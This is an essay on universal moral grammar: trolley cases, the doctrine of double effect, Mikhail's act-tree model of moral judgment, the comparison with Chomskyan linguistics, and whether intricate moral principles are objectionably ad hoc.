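# Universal Moral Grammar and the Defense of Intricate Moral Principles

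## Trolley cases, double effect and the comparison with grammar

Universal moral grammar is the hypothesized inborn part of the human capacity for moral judgment. Its proponents hold that it develops in each person, under the influence of upbringing, into a moral grammar, an unconscious system of rules and concepts by which the person classifies acts as permissible, forbidden or obligatory. The name comes from linguistics, because a fluent speaker can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to say why, and the hypothesis is that moral judgment works in much the same way. The legal scholar John Mikhail, the biologist Marc Hauser and the philosopher Susan Dwyer developed the hypothesis around 2000 from a few paragraphs by the philosopher John Rawls, who had borrowed the comparison from Noam Chomsky.

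The hypothesis belongs to psychology, but it bears on a dispute in moral philosophy. Some philosophers have used judgments about invented cases to develop principles with many conditions. Others immediately distrust these principles because they are so complicated. If moral judgment has a grammar, that complexity may be what we should expect.

### Three cases and a principle

In 1967 the British philosopher Philippa Foot, writing about abortion, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who must steer toward five people or toward one. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson later gave the choice to a passer-by and added further cases. In Bystander, a trolley is heading for five workers, and a bystander can throw a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one worker. In Footbridge, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge onto the rails, where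 his body will stop the trolley. In Transplant, a surgeon has five patients who will die without new organs and one healthy visitor whose organs would save them all. Bartels (2008) notes that people tend to accept throwing the switch and condemn pushing the man. Hardly anyone hesitates to condemn killing the visitor.

Counting lives cannot produce this pattern. Each case offers the same exchange, one death if the agent acts and five if not, so a rule that looks only at the number of deaths must treat all three alike. A defender of counting can bring in remoter consequences: if surgeons carved up visitors, people would stay away from hospitals. But few people would give up crossing bridges, and one can tell the hospital story so that nobody ever finds out, which does not make the surgeon's act seem much better. The familiar rule that killing is worse than letting die does not help either.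 In all three cases the agent who acts kills one person and the agent who holds back lets five die, so the rule condemns throwing the switch along with the rest. (Foot's driver is in a different position, since he kills somebody whichever way he steers. That is why Thomson's passer-by made the problem harder.)

The oldest candidate for the missing difference is the principle of double effect, which Catholic moralists developed from a remark by Thomas Aquinas about self-defense. In the definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives, one may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of bringing about a good result when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that result. Mikhail's version starts from an act that would otherwise be prohibited, such as battery, which is harmful contact without the victim's consent. The act may be permissible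 on four conditions:

1. The agent does not directly intend the prohibited act itself.
2. The agent directly intends the good effects and not the bad ones.
3. The good effects outweigh the bad effects.
4. No morally preferable alternative is available.

Whatever the agent uses as a means counts as directly intended. One way to see how the conditions separate the cases is to ask what would happen if the victim got away. If the worker on the side track jumped clear, the bystander's plan would work even better. But if the man on the bridge dodged, the plan would fail, and if the hospital visitor fled, the transplants couldn't happen. The third and fourth conditions give the same result in all three cases, so only the first two distinguish them.

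The traditional Catholic list, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the *New Catholic Encyclopedia*, begins differently, by requiring that the act itself be good or at least indifferent. Mikhail's wording has an advantage over any version that mentions only intending death. The pusher on the bridge needs only the man's body on the rails and would be glad if he survived, so one could argue that the pusher never intended the death. But the pusher plainly does intend the contact, which is battery.

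The principle of double effect may fit the trolley verdicts neatly but explain only a little of people's moral judgment elsewhere. The psychologist Fiery Cushman, who has worked with Hauser on these questions, grants that it captures a detectable pattern in people's judgments. But Cushman (2016) also describes the principle as hard for anybody to apply beyond contrived dilemmas, and calls its influence on ordinary judgments "Lilliputian" even by the standards of social psychology.

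### The charge that the principles are ad hoc

Double effect has four conditions, but it is still among the simpler principles that philosophers have proposed. They have kept inventing cases that it appears to get wrong, and have amended or replaced it in response. The results may be called intricate principles, meaning moral principles with many conditions, arrived at by fitting verdicts on closely matched cases. Frances Kamm's *Intricate Ethics* (2007) is the best-known work of this kind. She holds roughly that a greater good may itself cause a lesser harm, and so may a means that has the greater good as its "noncausal flip side", but that one may not cause the harm by a means that merely goes on to cause the good. Her principle permits turning the trolley, because the five being out of its path is the same thing as their being safe from it. It does not permit setting off a bomb that knocks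 the trolley aside and kills someone nearby, although that death is as much a side effect as the death on the side track.

Critics object that such principles are ad hoc, with each clause added only to fit some case. Given enough clauses, a principle can match any finite set of verdicts, so a good match is not strong evidence for it. Critics also object on moral grounds that it seems odd for the wrongness of a killing to depend on a distinction that takes a paragraph to state and that nobody had in mind when judging.

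A defender of universal moral grammar can reply that English is like this too. English speakers shorten "Frank is foolish" to "Frank's foolish", but they do not shorten "Frank is more foolish than Joe is" to "Frank is more foolish than Joe's". Hauser, Young and Cushman, in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, give the rule that another word must follow the *'s*. This rule is not quite enough, because "I wonder where Frank is today" cannot become "I wonder where Frank's today", even though a word follows. An accurate rule has to include something more, such as the gap that "where" leaves when it moves to the front of its clause, and no speaker has that gap in mind.

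A linguist who adds this condition because of that one sentence has fitted a rule to a case, but nobody calls an accurate account of English ad hoc for that reason. The linguist set out to describe what speakers know, and that knowledge turns out to be intricate. A defender of double effect, or even of Kamm's principle, can give the same defense if the moral philosopher's task is also to describe. That assumption has been disputed since the comparison first appeared.

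### From Chomsky to Rawls and after

Chomsky's linguistics starts from the fact that speakers can understand and judge an unlimited number of sentences they have never encountered. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" was new when he wrote it and means nothing, yet any English speaker recognizes it as grammatical. Chomsky therefore took knowledge of a language to be a system of rules, since a stock of sentences learned by imitation could not explain this ability. Children acquire the system mostly without instruction, from limited and often faulty speech, and he argued that a good part of it must be inborn. Linguists call the theory of that inborn part universal grammar.

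Rawls took the step into ethics in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971. In section 9 of the revised edition (1999), he points to the "potentially infinite number and variety of judgments" that people are prepared to make, and proposes to treat moral theory, provisionally, as the attempt to describe the capacity behind them. Such a description would be a set of principles which, joined to a person's beliefs about the circumstances, would lead to those same judgments; a list of the judgments would not be enough. Citing the opening pages of Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), he compares the task with describing a native speaker's sense of grammaticalness, which takes "theoretical constructions that far outrun the ad hoc precepts of our explicit grammatical knowledge". Rawls applies "ad hoc" to the simple rules that people can recite, and treats the elaborate theory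 as the remedy. He expects the same in ethics, where a correct account may in the end need "fairly sophisticated mathematics".

Rawls, however, did not value intricacy for its own sake. He asks readers to tolerate simplifications that bring out the general outline of their judgments, and warns that a counterexample may show only that a theory is wrong somewhere, which we knew already. The main argument of the book derives principles of justice from an agreement that people would make in the original position, an imagined situation of fair choice. In section 8 he goes further and writes that it is for the parties to this agreement "to decide how simple or complex they want the moral facts to be". On that view, the complexity of a principle of justice is partly a matter of choice, and nothing in the grammar of English corresponds to such a choice.

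In Section 9, Rawls also describes how principles and judgments should come to fit each other. The evidence is a person's considered judgments, which she makes with confidence and under conditions that favor good judgment. Even these may be distorted. Someone presented with an appealing account of her sense of justice may revise a judgment to agree with it, or keep the judgment and reject the account. She reaches reflective equilibrium when she has weighed the alternatives and her principles and judgments fit.

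Rawls distinguishes a modest form of reflective equilibrium from an ambitious one. In the modest form, a person considers only descriptions that already match her judgments apart from small discrepancies, and ends up with a tidier version of the view she had. In the ambitious form, she considers every description she might plausibly accept, together with all the relevant philosophical arguments, and her sense of justice may change radically. Rawls writes that moral philosophy is concerned with the ambitious form, although he doubts that anyone ever attains it. The comparison with grammar fits the modest form much better, because a speaker who finds "than Joe's" unacceptable does not change her mind on hearing an elegant theory that allows it.

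Readers have often blurred these differences. Mikhail (2011), in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, traces reflective equilibrium to Nelson Goodman's account of how to justify rules of inductive inference, and shows that Rawls explains it in two different ways. In section 4 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls uses it to justify his description of the original position, and in section 9 he uses it to describe a person's sense of justice.

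For some time the comparison attracted more criticism than use. R. M. Hare and Peter Singer were among those who objected that Rawls's method relied too much on what people happen to think. The comparison was revived as a research program in the late 1990s. In *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar* (1998), Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke posed three questions modeled strictly on Chomsky's: what moral knowledge consists of, how people acquire it and how they use it. Dwyer defended the comparison in 1999, and Mikhail wrote his 2000 Cornell dissertation on Rawls's version of it. Hauser brought it to a general public in *Moral Minds* (2006), whose basic argument, according to a 2007 review in the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, is that the moral sense is "evolved and inbuilt, somewhat like our capacity for language". On this view, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality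 and Cognitive Science*, the moral capacity and some basic constraints are innate, and culture selects and prunes local moralities within those limits.

### The terms borrowed from linguistics

Linguists distinguish competence, what a person tacitly knows, from performance, the use of that knowledge in behavior, which memory, attention and other factors also affect. A tired speaker who says "the keys to the cabinet is on the table" and then corrects herself has made an error of performance. The corresponding cases in ethics are the judgments that Rawls sets aside, such as those people make when they are frightened or stand to gain. According to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* notice of Mikhail's *Elements of Moral Cognition*, Mikhail considers this sort of idealization necessary to any serious study of a cognitive system because it makes the system simple enough for a theory to handle.

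The distinction between competence and performance is harder to apply in ethics than it looks. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, recounted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people chose between two programs against a disease that threatened 600 lives. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, people preferred the program whose outcome was certain by three to one. When the same outcomes were described as deaths, the preference almost exactly reversed. Since the options were the same, a moral grammarian will want to attribute the reversal to performance. But small changes of wording also shifted the verdicts that Mikhail and colleagues collected, and they count those shifts as evidence about competence because, they argue, the new words led people to represent a different action. Moral grammarians therefore need some further evidence, beyond the shift itself,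 to tell whether it reflects competence or performance.

Operative principles are the ones that actually produce a person's judgments, and express principles are the ones the person cites to explain them. Every English speaker obeys the rule about "than Joe's", but almost none can state it. In three experiments, Mikhail and colleagues asked 125 adults aged 18 to 60 whether various actions were permissible. The verdicts were widely shared and matched the predictions of their model, which diagrams the structure of each action as an act tree. The reasons people gave varied widely, and they were consistently unable to state the principles that the model attributed to them. This result goes against the older method of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who took people's justifications as his main evidence of moral development. Hauser and colleagues compare that method to asking a child why one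 can say "Frank is there" but not "Where Frank's?" and expecting the child to state the rule. The result is also slightly at odds with Rawls's hope that one set of principles would yield both people's judgments and their supporting reasons.

A theory has descriptive adequacy when it correctly describes the mature system of knowledge, and so explains the judgments that the system yields. A descriptively adequate grammar of English admits "Romeo loves Juliet" and excludes "Him loves her", using the rules that speakers follow. A descriptively adequate moral theory would permit the switch and forbid the push, using the principles that people follow. A theory that reached the same verdicts using different principles would fit the judgments but describe the system incorrectly.

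Explanatory adequacy also requires the theory to explain how people acquire the system from an initial state plus experience. For English, it must show how children come to avoid "than Joe's" when nobody has listed the exceptions for them. For morality, it must show how a child taught mostly "don't hit" and "say sorry" comes to distinguish a means from a side effect. Mikhail and colleagues reason that people cannot have been taught explicitly what they cannot state, and propose that the principles develop from an innate faculty. The first step is sound, but the second needs more support, since people also pick up accents and manners without explicit teaching, and these are not thought to be innate.

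A theory is normatively adequate when the principles it states are justified. In morality, the question is whether killing one person as a side effect of saving five really is more defensible than killing one as the means. The closest equivalent in language is a schoolroom rule, such as the one against splitting infinitives, which prescribes how people ought to speak regardless of how they do speak. Linguists leave such rules out of a grammar and lose nothing by it. Moral philosophers cannot dismiss the question of justification so easily, because for most of them it is the reason for doing moral philosophy.

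How far the comparison with grammar can support an intricate principle therefore depends on three questions. Does double effect, or something close to it, correctly describe how people judge? If it does, does its intricacy still count against it? And if the description is correct and its intricacy is no objection, does that give anyone a reason to obey the principle?

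## How the moral grammar model reaches a verdict

To find out whether people judge by double effect, we first need to know what a mind would have to do to judge that way. Mikhail gave an answer in a 2007 paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* and worked it out at length in his book *Elements of Moral Cognition*. The chapter with the formal model, *Moral Grammar and Intuitive Jurisprudence* (2011), opens with Kant's reply to a critic who had complained that the *Groundwork* contained no new principle of morality, only a new formula. Kant welcomed the complaint, asking who would want to invent morality as if the world had never known what duty is. Mikhail likewise hopes to write down precisely what people already know.

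### Finite minds and unlimited cases

The argument for a moral grammar starts from Chomsky's point that memorized sentences cannot explain what speakers know. A finite brain cannot store an unlimited list, so it must contain what Mikhail, in a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, calls "a recipe or program of some sort". People can also judge an unlimited number of unfamiliar actions, so by the same reasoning they must use a recipe for moral judgment too.

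Hauser, Young and Cushman (2006), in *Reviving Rawls' Linguistic Analogy*, add that actions resemble the sounds of speech, because they are separate units that people can combine without limit. Raising an elbow usually means nothing, but raising it and swinging it into somebody's face means a good deal. Actions keep their identity when they combine, unlike red and white paint, which blend into pink, so the same parts in a different arrangement can get a different verdict. A mother who hits her three-year-old for no reason does something forbidden, but a three-year-old who hits his mother for no reason probably does not. Because nobody could memorize a verdict for every arrangement, a person needs a principle with blanks for the agent, the intention, the act and the consequence.

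This argument is sound, but we can learn little from it about which principles people have. For example, the rule "Do whatever leaves the most people alive" applies to every possible case and is short enough for a finite mind to hold easily. To show that people use Mikhail's principles in particular, we have to look at the verdicts they reach and the information they have when they reach them.

### What the story leaves out

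In Hauser and colleagues' online version of Footbridge, a man named Frank can shove a large man. Readers learn the physical facts and Frank's two options, then answer whether it is morally permissible for him to shove the man.

People answer such questions quickly and with confidence. Yet there is not a word in the story about what Frank intends, or about whether the man agrees to being shoved. The words "battery", "means" and "side effect" do not occur either. If people judge by double effect, they must be supplying all of this themselves. Mikhail calls this the poverty of the perceptual stimulus. (The better-known argument from how little moral teaching children receive concerns where the grammar comes from, which is a separate matter.)

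Vision poses a similar problem. The light on the retina forms a flat pattern, but the viewer sees solid objects at various distances, so the visual system must be adding something. In lecture slides, Mikhail (2017) quotes the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels at which one can explain such a system: what it computes and why, the procedure it uses, and the hardware that runs the procedure. Marr considered the first level critically important, and warned against drawing conclusions from brain data without a clear idea of what the brain needs to work out. Mikhail's model belongs on the first level. Its steps are ordered because some need the results of others, and this order need not match the sequence of events in the brain.

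The model has three parts. Deontic rules, which concern duty, determine which acts are forbidden. Structural descriptions are act trees that represent actions in the way the rules require. Conversion rules turn the words of a story, or the sight of an event, into a structural description.

### The deontic rules

Permissible, forbidden and obligatory are three statuses, but a theory needs only one of them as its starting point. An act is permissible if it is not forbidden, and it is obligatory if leaving it undone is forbidden. A moral grammar can therefore consist mostly of prohibitions, together with the conditions under which they lapse. Mikhail's model of the trolley cases uses four rules:

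1. A ban on intentional battery.
2. A ban on intentional homicide.
3. The rescue principle, which forbids failing to prevent a death when one could do so without endangering oneself or violating a more basic precept.
4. The principle of double effect, which can lift the bans on battery and homicide.

Battery and homicide are legal concepts, and Mikhail thinks ordinary people have unconscious knowledge of very similar concepts. The rescue principle has less basis in law, since English and American common law recognize no general duty to save a stranger.

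Battery is the most important concept for the trolley cases, and Mikhail has revised his definition of it. His early work used a formula from the legal scholar William Prosser, which defines battery as contact with a person that is neither permitted nor privileged (as contact in self-defense would be). In *Any Animal Whatever*, Mikhail (2013) adds two conditions. The contact must be harmful, since otherwise an unwelcome tap on the shoulder would count, and it must result from an act rather than an omission. A bystander who leaves the switch alone therefore commits no battery against the five, although the trolley hits them.

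The better definition comes from the *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of American law on the wrongs for which one person can sue another. In its second edition, of 1965, harmful battery has three elements:

Harmful battery = an act + an intention to cause harmful or offensive contact + harmful contact as the result

The first edition also listed the absence of consent and of privilege as elements, but the second treats consent and privilege as defenses that the accused may raise. Mikhail thinks this division may correspond to something in the mind. He conjectures that some animals, like humans, can recognize the basic wrong, but that the ability to recognize a justification may be uniquely human. Double effect is such a justification, and it applies only after a person has recognized that the act would normally be wrong.

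In tort law, a person intends a contact if he wants it or is substantially certain that his act will cause it. The bystander who sends a trolley into a workman therefore commits battery in the legal sense, and double effect is needed to excuse it.

### Act trees

A person can perform many acts with one bodily movement. For example, a bystander throws a switch by moving his hand, turns a train by throwing the switch, and saves five people and kills one by turning the train. The philosopher Alvin Goldman analyzed this "by" relation in 1970, and Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke used it in their 1998 paper to represent the actions that people judge.

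In the resulting tree, the trunk runs from the agent's first action up to the agent's end. Events on the trunk below the end are means, and the branches are side effects, which the agent causes but does not need. Two people may watch the same movement and put different events on the trunk, and according to Mikhail's theory they will then tend to disagree about whether the act was permissible. Experimenters can check which tree someone has in mind by asking whether the agent did one thing "by" doing another or "in order to" do another.

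### From the story to the tree

A listener starts with temporal structure, putting events in the order in which they happen, because people do not always tell them in that order. She then works out the causal structure, using the sequence of events and what she knows about trolleys, rails and bodies to connect the events into chains of cause and effect. She does this for each thing the agent might do, including doing nothing. At this stage she has to split some verbs, because they contain a cause and an effect in one word. To kill a man is to cause him to die, and to throw him off a bridge is to make him fall by moving him. "Shove the man, killing him" thus becomes a chain with several links.

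The next task is to sort the effects into good and bad, which gives the moral structure. Mikhail uses rewrite rules, a device from linguistics that replaces one symbol with another. For the trolley cases he needs only two:

- the death of a person → a bad effect
- the prevention of a bad effect → a good effect

The second rule can apply to the result of the first. The death of the five would be a bad effect, so preventing it is a good effect. Neither rule applies to an event such as a train changing tracks, so that event stays neutral.

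The listener works out the intentional structure, by deciding what the agent is trying to do, only after she has judged the effects good or bad. She needs those judgments because she is not told the agent's aim and has little to infer it from except the effects. Mikhail proposes that, unless there is evidence to the contrary, she presumes the agent is "a person of good will who pursues good and avoids evil". She therefore takes the good effect to be the end, the events that lead to it to be means, and a bad effect that does not lead to it to be a side effect.

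Like the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial, this presumption gives way to evidence. If the storyteller adds that the bystander had hated the man on the side track for years and threw the switch to get rid of him, the man's death becomes the goal and the rescue of the five a side effect. The two versions have the same causal chains but very different trees. Sydney Levine, Alan Leslie and Mikhail later wrote a paper about the presumption, *Presumed Innocent?* (2018).

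The presumption also applies only to the agent's end, not to the means. If a harm is a necessary step in causing the good effect, the listener has to conclude that even a well-meaning agent who acts is using the harm as a means.

Finally, the listener identifies wrongs such as battery and homicide among the events, which gives the deontic structure. Homicide is easy to identify because she already has the death and its cause. Battery takes another inference, because contact is usually not a wrong if the victim consents, and stories of this kind do not include whether he does. On Mikhail's account, the listener assumes that the man does not consent to being hit by a train, because people generally want to stay alive. She would drop this assumption if she learned that he had volunteered.

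Each of these inferences is simple, and a lawyer would make most of them without comment. A much bolder claim is that ordinary people make all of them within a few seconds of hearing about a trolley problem, without noticing.

### Bystander

In Mikhail's version the bystander is called Hank. The events, in order, are that Hank throws the switch, the train turns onto the side track, the five are out of danger, the train hits the man and the man dies. The causal chain forks when the train turns. One fork goes to the safety of the five, and the other goes through the collision to the man's death. The man's death is a bad effect, and the prevention of five deaths is a good one, so Hank presumably throws the switch to save the five. He needs to turn the train for that purpose, but he has no need for the train to hit anybody. Since the man presumably does not consent to the collision, it is a battery,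 and his death is a homicide. The tree, which starts at the bottom, looks like this:

```
saving the five   [END: good]
   |
   |     killing the man   [SIDE EFFECT: homicide]
   |        |
   |     causing the train to hit the man   [SIDE EFFECT: battery]
   |    /
turning the train   [MEANS: neutral]
   |
throwing the switch   [MEANS: neutral]
```

Both wrongs, the battery and the homicide, are on the branch. Hank knows that he will commit them, so throwing the switch would be forbidden unless the principle of double effect permitted it. All four of its conditions hold: Hank directly intends neither wrong, he directly intends the good effect, five lives outweigh one, and the only alternative, doing nothing, would be worse. The act is therefore permissible, as most people believe.

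Hank may throw the switch, but it does not follow that he must. If the side track were empty, the rescue principle would oblige him to throw it, because he could save five people without harming anyone. With a man on the track, he can save them only by killing, and the exception for more basic precepts presumably keeps the rescue principle from applying. On this reading, he may also leave the switch alone.

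Comparing five lives with one is trivial here because the story makes every outcome certain. For cases with risk, Mikhail borrows a formula that the legal scholar Henry Terry set out in 1915 for the law of negligence. It has five variables: the size of the risk, the value of what the agent endangers, the value of what the agent hopes to secure, the probability that taking the risk will secure it, and the probability that it would be lost if the agent did not take the risk. The arithmetic may not belong to the moral faculty. Dwyer, Huebner and Hauser (2010), in *The Linguistic Analogy*, stress that the faculty has to exchange information with other systems in the mind, such as the sense of number.

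### Footbridge

Mikhail's man on the footbridge is Ian. If he acts, he touches the large man, throws him off the bridge and thereby causes the train to hit him, which slows the train so that the five can escape. The man dies. Again there is one death on the bad side and the prevention of five on the good side, and again the listener presumes that Ian wants to save the five. But this time the chain does not fork before the collision. The five are safe only because the train hits the man, so the collision has to go on the trunk, along with everything Ian does to bring it about:

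```
saving the five   [END: good]
   |
   |     killing the man   [SIDE EFFECT: homicide]
   |    /
causing the train to hit the man   [MEANS: battery]
   |
throwing the man off the bridge   [MEANS: battery]
   |
touching the man   [MEANS: battery]
```

Touching the man is a battery because he would never agree to what it begins. Throwing him and causing the train to hit him are batteries for the same reason. Ian directly intends all three because he needs them as means to save the five. So even though five lives outweigh one, the principle of double effect does not justify the batteries, and the act is forbidden.

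Even here the homicide is a side effect, since Ian does not need the man dead, so the model must include a ban on battery as well as one on killing. The model prohibits the surgeon's act in Transplant on the same grounds, because he has to cut into the visitor to get the organs.

### The same switch, two trees

Bystander and Footbridge differ in many ways apart from the position of the battery. One involves a switch and the other a shove, so a skeptic could say that the trees are just a complicated way to record that people dislike shoving. Mikhail therefore wrote cases that remove such differences. Ned and Oscar each stand beside a switch that would send the train briefly onto a side track before it rejoins the main line. In both cases, throwing the switch would kill a man on the side track, and the train would slow down enough for the five to escape.

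In Ned's case, the train slows down because it hits the heavy man, and throwing the switch would achieve nothing if he were not there. The collision therefore goes on the trunk of the act tree, and Ned's act is forbidden. In Oscar's case, a heavy object behind the man slows the train. The collision with the man contributes nothing, so it goes on a branch, and Oscar's act is permissible. Both agents make the same movement, and the same numbers of people die and are saved. A rule about means can distinguish the two cases, but rules about pushing or numbers cannot.

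A majority of the people Mikhail asked agreed with the model in both cases, although the majority against Ned was tiny. The model produces a yes or a no, and Mikhail counts the more common answer as the considered judgment. Mark Phelan, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, calls this step dubious. He has a point, since English speakers do not split almost evenly on whether "Him loves her" is a sentence.

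Phelan also objects to a shortcut in the formal definitions. In the model, one act knowingly generates another if the two acts are different, the first happens before the second, and the first results in the second. None of these conditions concerns what the agent knows. Phelan imagines that Sam, hitting a ball off a tee for the first time, breaks the neighbor's window. The case meets all three conditions, but nobody would say that Sam knowingly broke the window. Mikhail avoids this problem by stipulating that the agents in his stories know what the effects of their acts will be. This is harmless for most trolley stories, since the agent can see the train and the people on the track. To be a general theory of moral judgment, the model would need another conversion rule to determine what an agent knows.

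Phelan thinks the stipulation matters even within the trolley cases, such as Victor's. Victor throws a switch that drops a large man off a footbridge into the path of the train. Of the people Mikhail asked, 37% would permit this, compared with 10% for Ian. Under the model, Ian commits three batteries and Victor only two, because Victor never touches the man, and fewer batteries might make an act seem less bad. Phelan doubts that ordinary people regard the touch as a separate battery that Ian knows he is committing. If they don't, the two men commit the same number.

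The model's verdict does not depend on the number of batteries, since a single one among the means is enough to make an act forbidden, and most people condemned both Victor and Ian. But the model has no rule for how many people will condemn an act, or how strongly. The gap between 10% and 37% is also what one would expect if people object to the push itself, as some rival theories hold.

### How the proponents differ

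Hauser and colleagues agree with Mikhail that people must analyze an action before they can judge it. They distinguish a strong and a weak form of this claim. In the strong form, the analysis produces the verdict, and emotion and conscious reasoning come afterward, if they come at all. This implies that switching off the emotional circuits in a person's brain would leave her judgments normal, although her behavior might become appalling. In the weak form, the analysis only provides input to emotion and reasoning, which may then settle the verdict. Mikhail defends something close to the strong form for judgments about bodily harm. He thinks emotions respond to these judgments rather than produce them.

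The weak form is much easier to accept. To react differently to Ned and Oscar, people must notice the difference between the two cases, which requires them to represent what causes what. Somebody who thinks that moral judgment is mostly emotion can accept this. Only the strong form makes moral grammar a theory of how people reach verdicts.

Hauser's version differs more from Mikhail's in its treatment of culture. It borrows an idea from Chomsky's later work, in which universal grammar consists of fixed principles plus parameters, which are like switches with a few settings. For example, the verb comes before its object in English and after it in Japanese. On this theory, a child needs to hear only a few sentences to set the switch for word order. In Edge's *A universal grammar of [mental] life* (2006), an essay in an online collection, Hauser applies the idea to mental life in general, including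 music and mathematics. A few abstract rules generate the possibilities, and a learning mechanism "prunes the range of possible systems" to a limited set.

Hauser and colleagues suggest that every culture generally forbids killing but sets its own exceptions. Their example is adultery. In several Arab countries, as they describe it, if a husband catches his wife with another man, her relatives are expected to kill her to remove the family's shame. In the American South, historically, the husband was expected to kill her to recover his honor. Hauser and colleagues ask whether a parameter accounts for such differences, but they do not list the parameters or their possible settings. Without a list, it is hard to tell a parameter from a custom that people simply learn.

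Adults find it much harder than children to learn a second language, and Hauser and colleagues ask whether moral learning works the same way, as a parametric theory predicts. If it does, adult newcomers to a culture should have to memorize its rules one faux pas at a time, while the natives' children pick them up without effort. Hauser and colleagues also acknowledge that morality differs from language in that people who discover the principles behind their moral judgments may begin to use them consciously, whereas a linguist who discovers a rule of grammar goes on speaking as before.

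Mikhail's derivations contain no parameters for a culture to set. The verdicts on Hank and Ian follow from rules that he takes to be shared, and he has said that natural moral systems agree with one another more than natural languages do. This is an empirical claim that his definitions don't settle. He describes a moral grammar as a system in an individual's head, an "I-morality", rather than the external code of a society, so two people could in principle have different ones. For theoretical purposes, he follows Rawls in supposing that people whose judgments are in reflective equilibrium have approximately the same principles, or fall into a few groups that correspond to the traditional moral doctrines.

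In their paper, Dwyer, Huebner and Hauser define the comparison with language as a search for a small set of implicit rules and structures behind the apparently unlimited capacity to judge. That definition fits both Mikhail's uniform rules and Hauser's switches. The legal theorist Matthias Mahlmann, a more recent proponent, leans toward uniformity. In his *mentalist theory of ethics and law* (2023), he looks for generative principles that are the same across the species, and he treats "universal moral grammar" as a metaphor for them. Mikhail himself has left the question open. In his 2017 slides, he wrote "How much diversity?" beside a diagram that places moral grammar between an input and a verdict such as "permissible".

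## Whether intricacy counts against a theory of competence

Mikhail's model needs four deontic rules, an act tree and a presumption of good will to conclude that Hank may throw a switch. Somebody who already found double effect too complicated will not like it any better in this form. The comparison with grammar provides a reply, which can be set out as an argument:

1. A principle such as double effect, when it is offered as part of a moral grammar, describes part of the mental system that produces people's moral judgments.
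2. Mental systems of this kind can be complex, and the people who have them usually cannot state their rules.
3. An accurate description of a complex system may itself have to be complex.
4. Therefore the complexity of a principle is not, by itself, a reason to think the description is wrong.

The rule about "than Joe's" is not the only example from English that supports the second premise. As an essay in Inference points out, native speakers say "He met his wife in Italy" and find "He met in Italy his wife" odd, yet "He met in Italy his wife of three days" sounds better to them. Speakers evidently keep the object next to its verb unless the object is long. How long it must be depends on the phrase that comes between, so a full statement of the rule would have to compare the two. Hardly any speaker could state this rule either. The rule "the object follows the verb" would be simpler, but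 it would describe English less accurately.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion is modest. It does not show that any intricate principle is correct, and it does not directly help philosophers who offer their principles as truths about right and wrong rather than as descriptions of a mind. A critic can also accept the conclusion and object only to how philosophers built the principles, one clause at a time.

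### Comparing two grammars

Whether that history matters depends on what we expect of a theory. Mikhail takes over a distinction that Chomsky drew in *Syntactic Structures* (1957). A discovery procedure would construct the correct grammar mechanically from a body of data. A decision procedure would take a finished grammar and determine whether it is the best one for the data. An evaluation procedure would take two finished grammars and determine which is better. (Rawls's early paper "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics" uses the phrase in a different sense, for a reasonable way of settling moral questions.)

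Like Chomsky, Mikhail asks only for an evaluation procedure, which compares two principles that somebody has already written down. No science has a mechanical method for turning observations into theories, so it would be odd to demand one from linguistics or ethics. A decision procedure, which would determine whether a given principle is the best one, is nearly as much to ask, since an unlimited number of principles agree with any finite set of verdicts and nobody can check one principle against all the others.

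On this view, a theorist may find a principle in any way, including by guessing and patching. The objection that a clause was added only because of Footbridge concerns how the theorist found the clause, and it does not show that any rival is better.

If two grammars cover the same sentences equally well, linguists prefer the simpler one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Noam Chomsky*, Chomsky's model of the language faculty began as a complex system of rules and now consists essentially of constrained recursion, an operation that can apply repeatedly to its own output. He came to think that a much simpler system could underlie the intricacy of a language like English. So defenders of double effect or of Kamm's principles need to do more than point out that minds are complicated, because something simpler might produce the same verdicts.

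### Twelve verdicts

In *Responses to Commentators on Intricate Ethics* (2008), Kamm summarizes the complaint that she invents ad hoc distinctions and keeps adding "epicycles", the small extra circles Ptolemy used to make his astronomy match the paths of the planets. Statisticians call this fault overfitting. A theory overfits when it has so much freedom that it would have matched any data.

Mikhail tested his model on twelve trolley cases. If each case gets a yes or a no, there are 2^12 = 4,096 possible patterns of verdicts. Now suppose that a theorist makes k yes-or-no choices in writing a principle, such as whether omissions can count as battery, or whether harmless contact can. These choices allow at most 2^k different principles, which can match at most 2^k of the patterns. (They may match fewer, because two principles can agree about all twelve cases.)

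With k = 3, the theorist has at most 8 principles to choose from. If all 4,096 patterns of verdicts were equally likely, the chance that one of the 8 would fit would be at most 8/4,096, or 1 in 512, so a perfect fit would be impressive. With k = 12, there may be a principle for every pattern. If so, one of them would have fitted whatever people had said, and the fit is no evidence for the theory. Between these values, each additional choice doubles the maximum chance of a lucky match.

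This calculation is useful, but moral verdicts are not random, and some are so easy that every serious theory gets them right. If six of the twelve were like that, only the other six would distinguish between the theories. Six verdicts allow 2^6 = 64 patterns, so the chance of a lucky match with k = 3 would rise to 1 in 8.

It is also hard to know what k is. The agents in five of Mikhail's cases are called Hank, Ian, Ned, Oscar and Victor, and under the model only Hank and Oscar may act. The rule that an agent may act if his name begins with H or O gives the same five verdicts. It is much shorter than double effect and appears to contain hardly any choices, but whoever made it up could have included or excluded each of the 26 letters of the alphabet, so k was 26.

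Double effect has hidden choices too. Someone had to decide what counts as battery, which effects are bad, and where one event ends and the next begins, and a finished principle does not show how many alternatives its author tried. Mikhail has an advantage because other people made many of these choices long before anyone wrote a trolley case. Aquinas was thinking about self-defense, and the lawyers who defined battery were thinking about brawls and botched operations. Still, the law provides more than one definition of battery, and Mikhail has revised his, so k is not zero.

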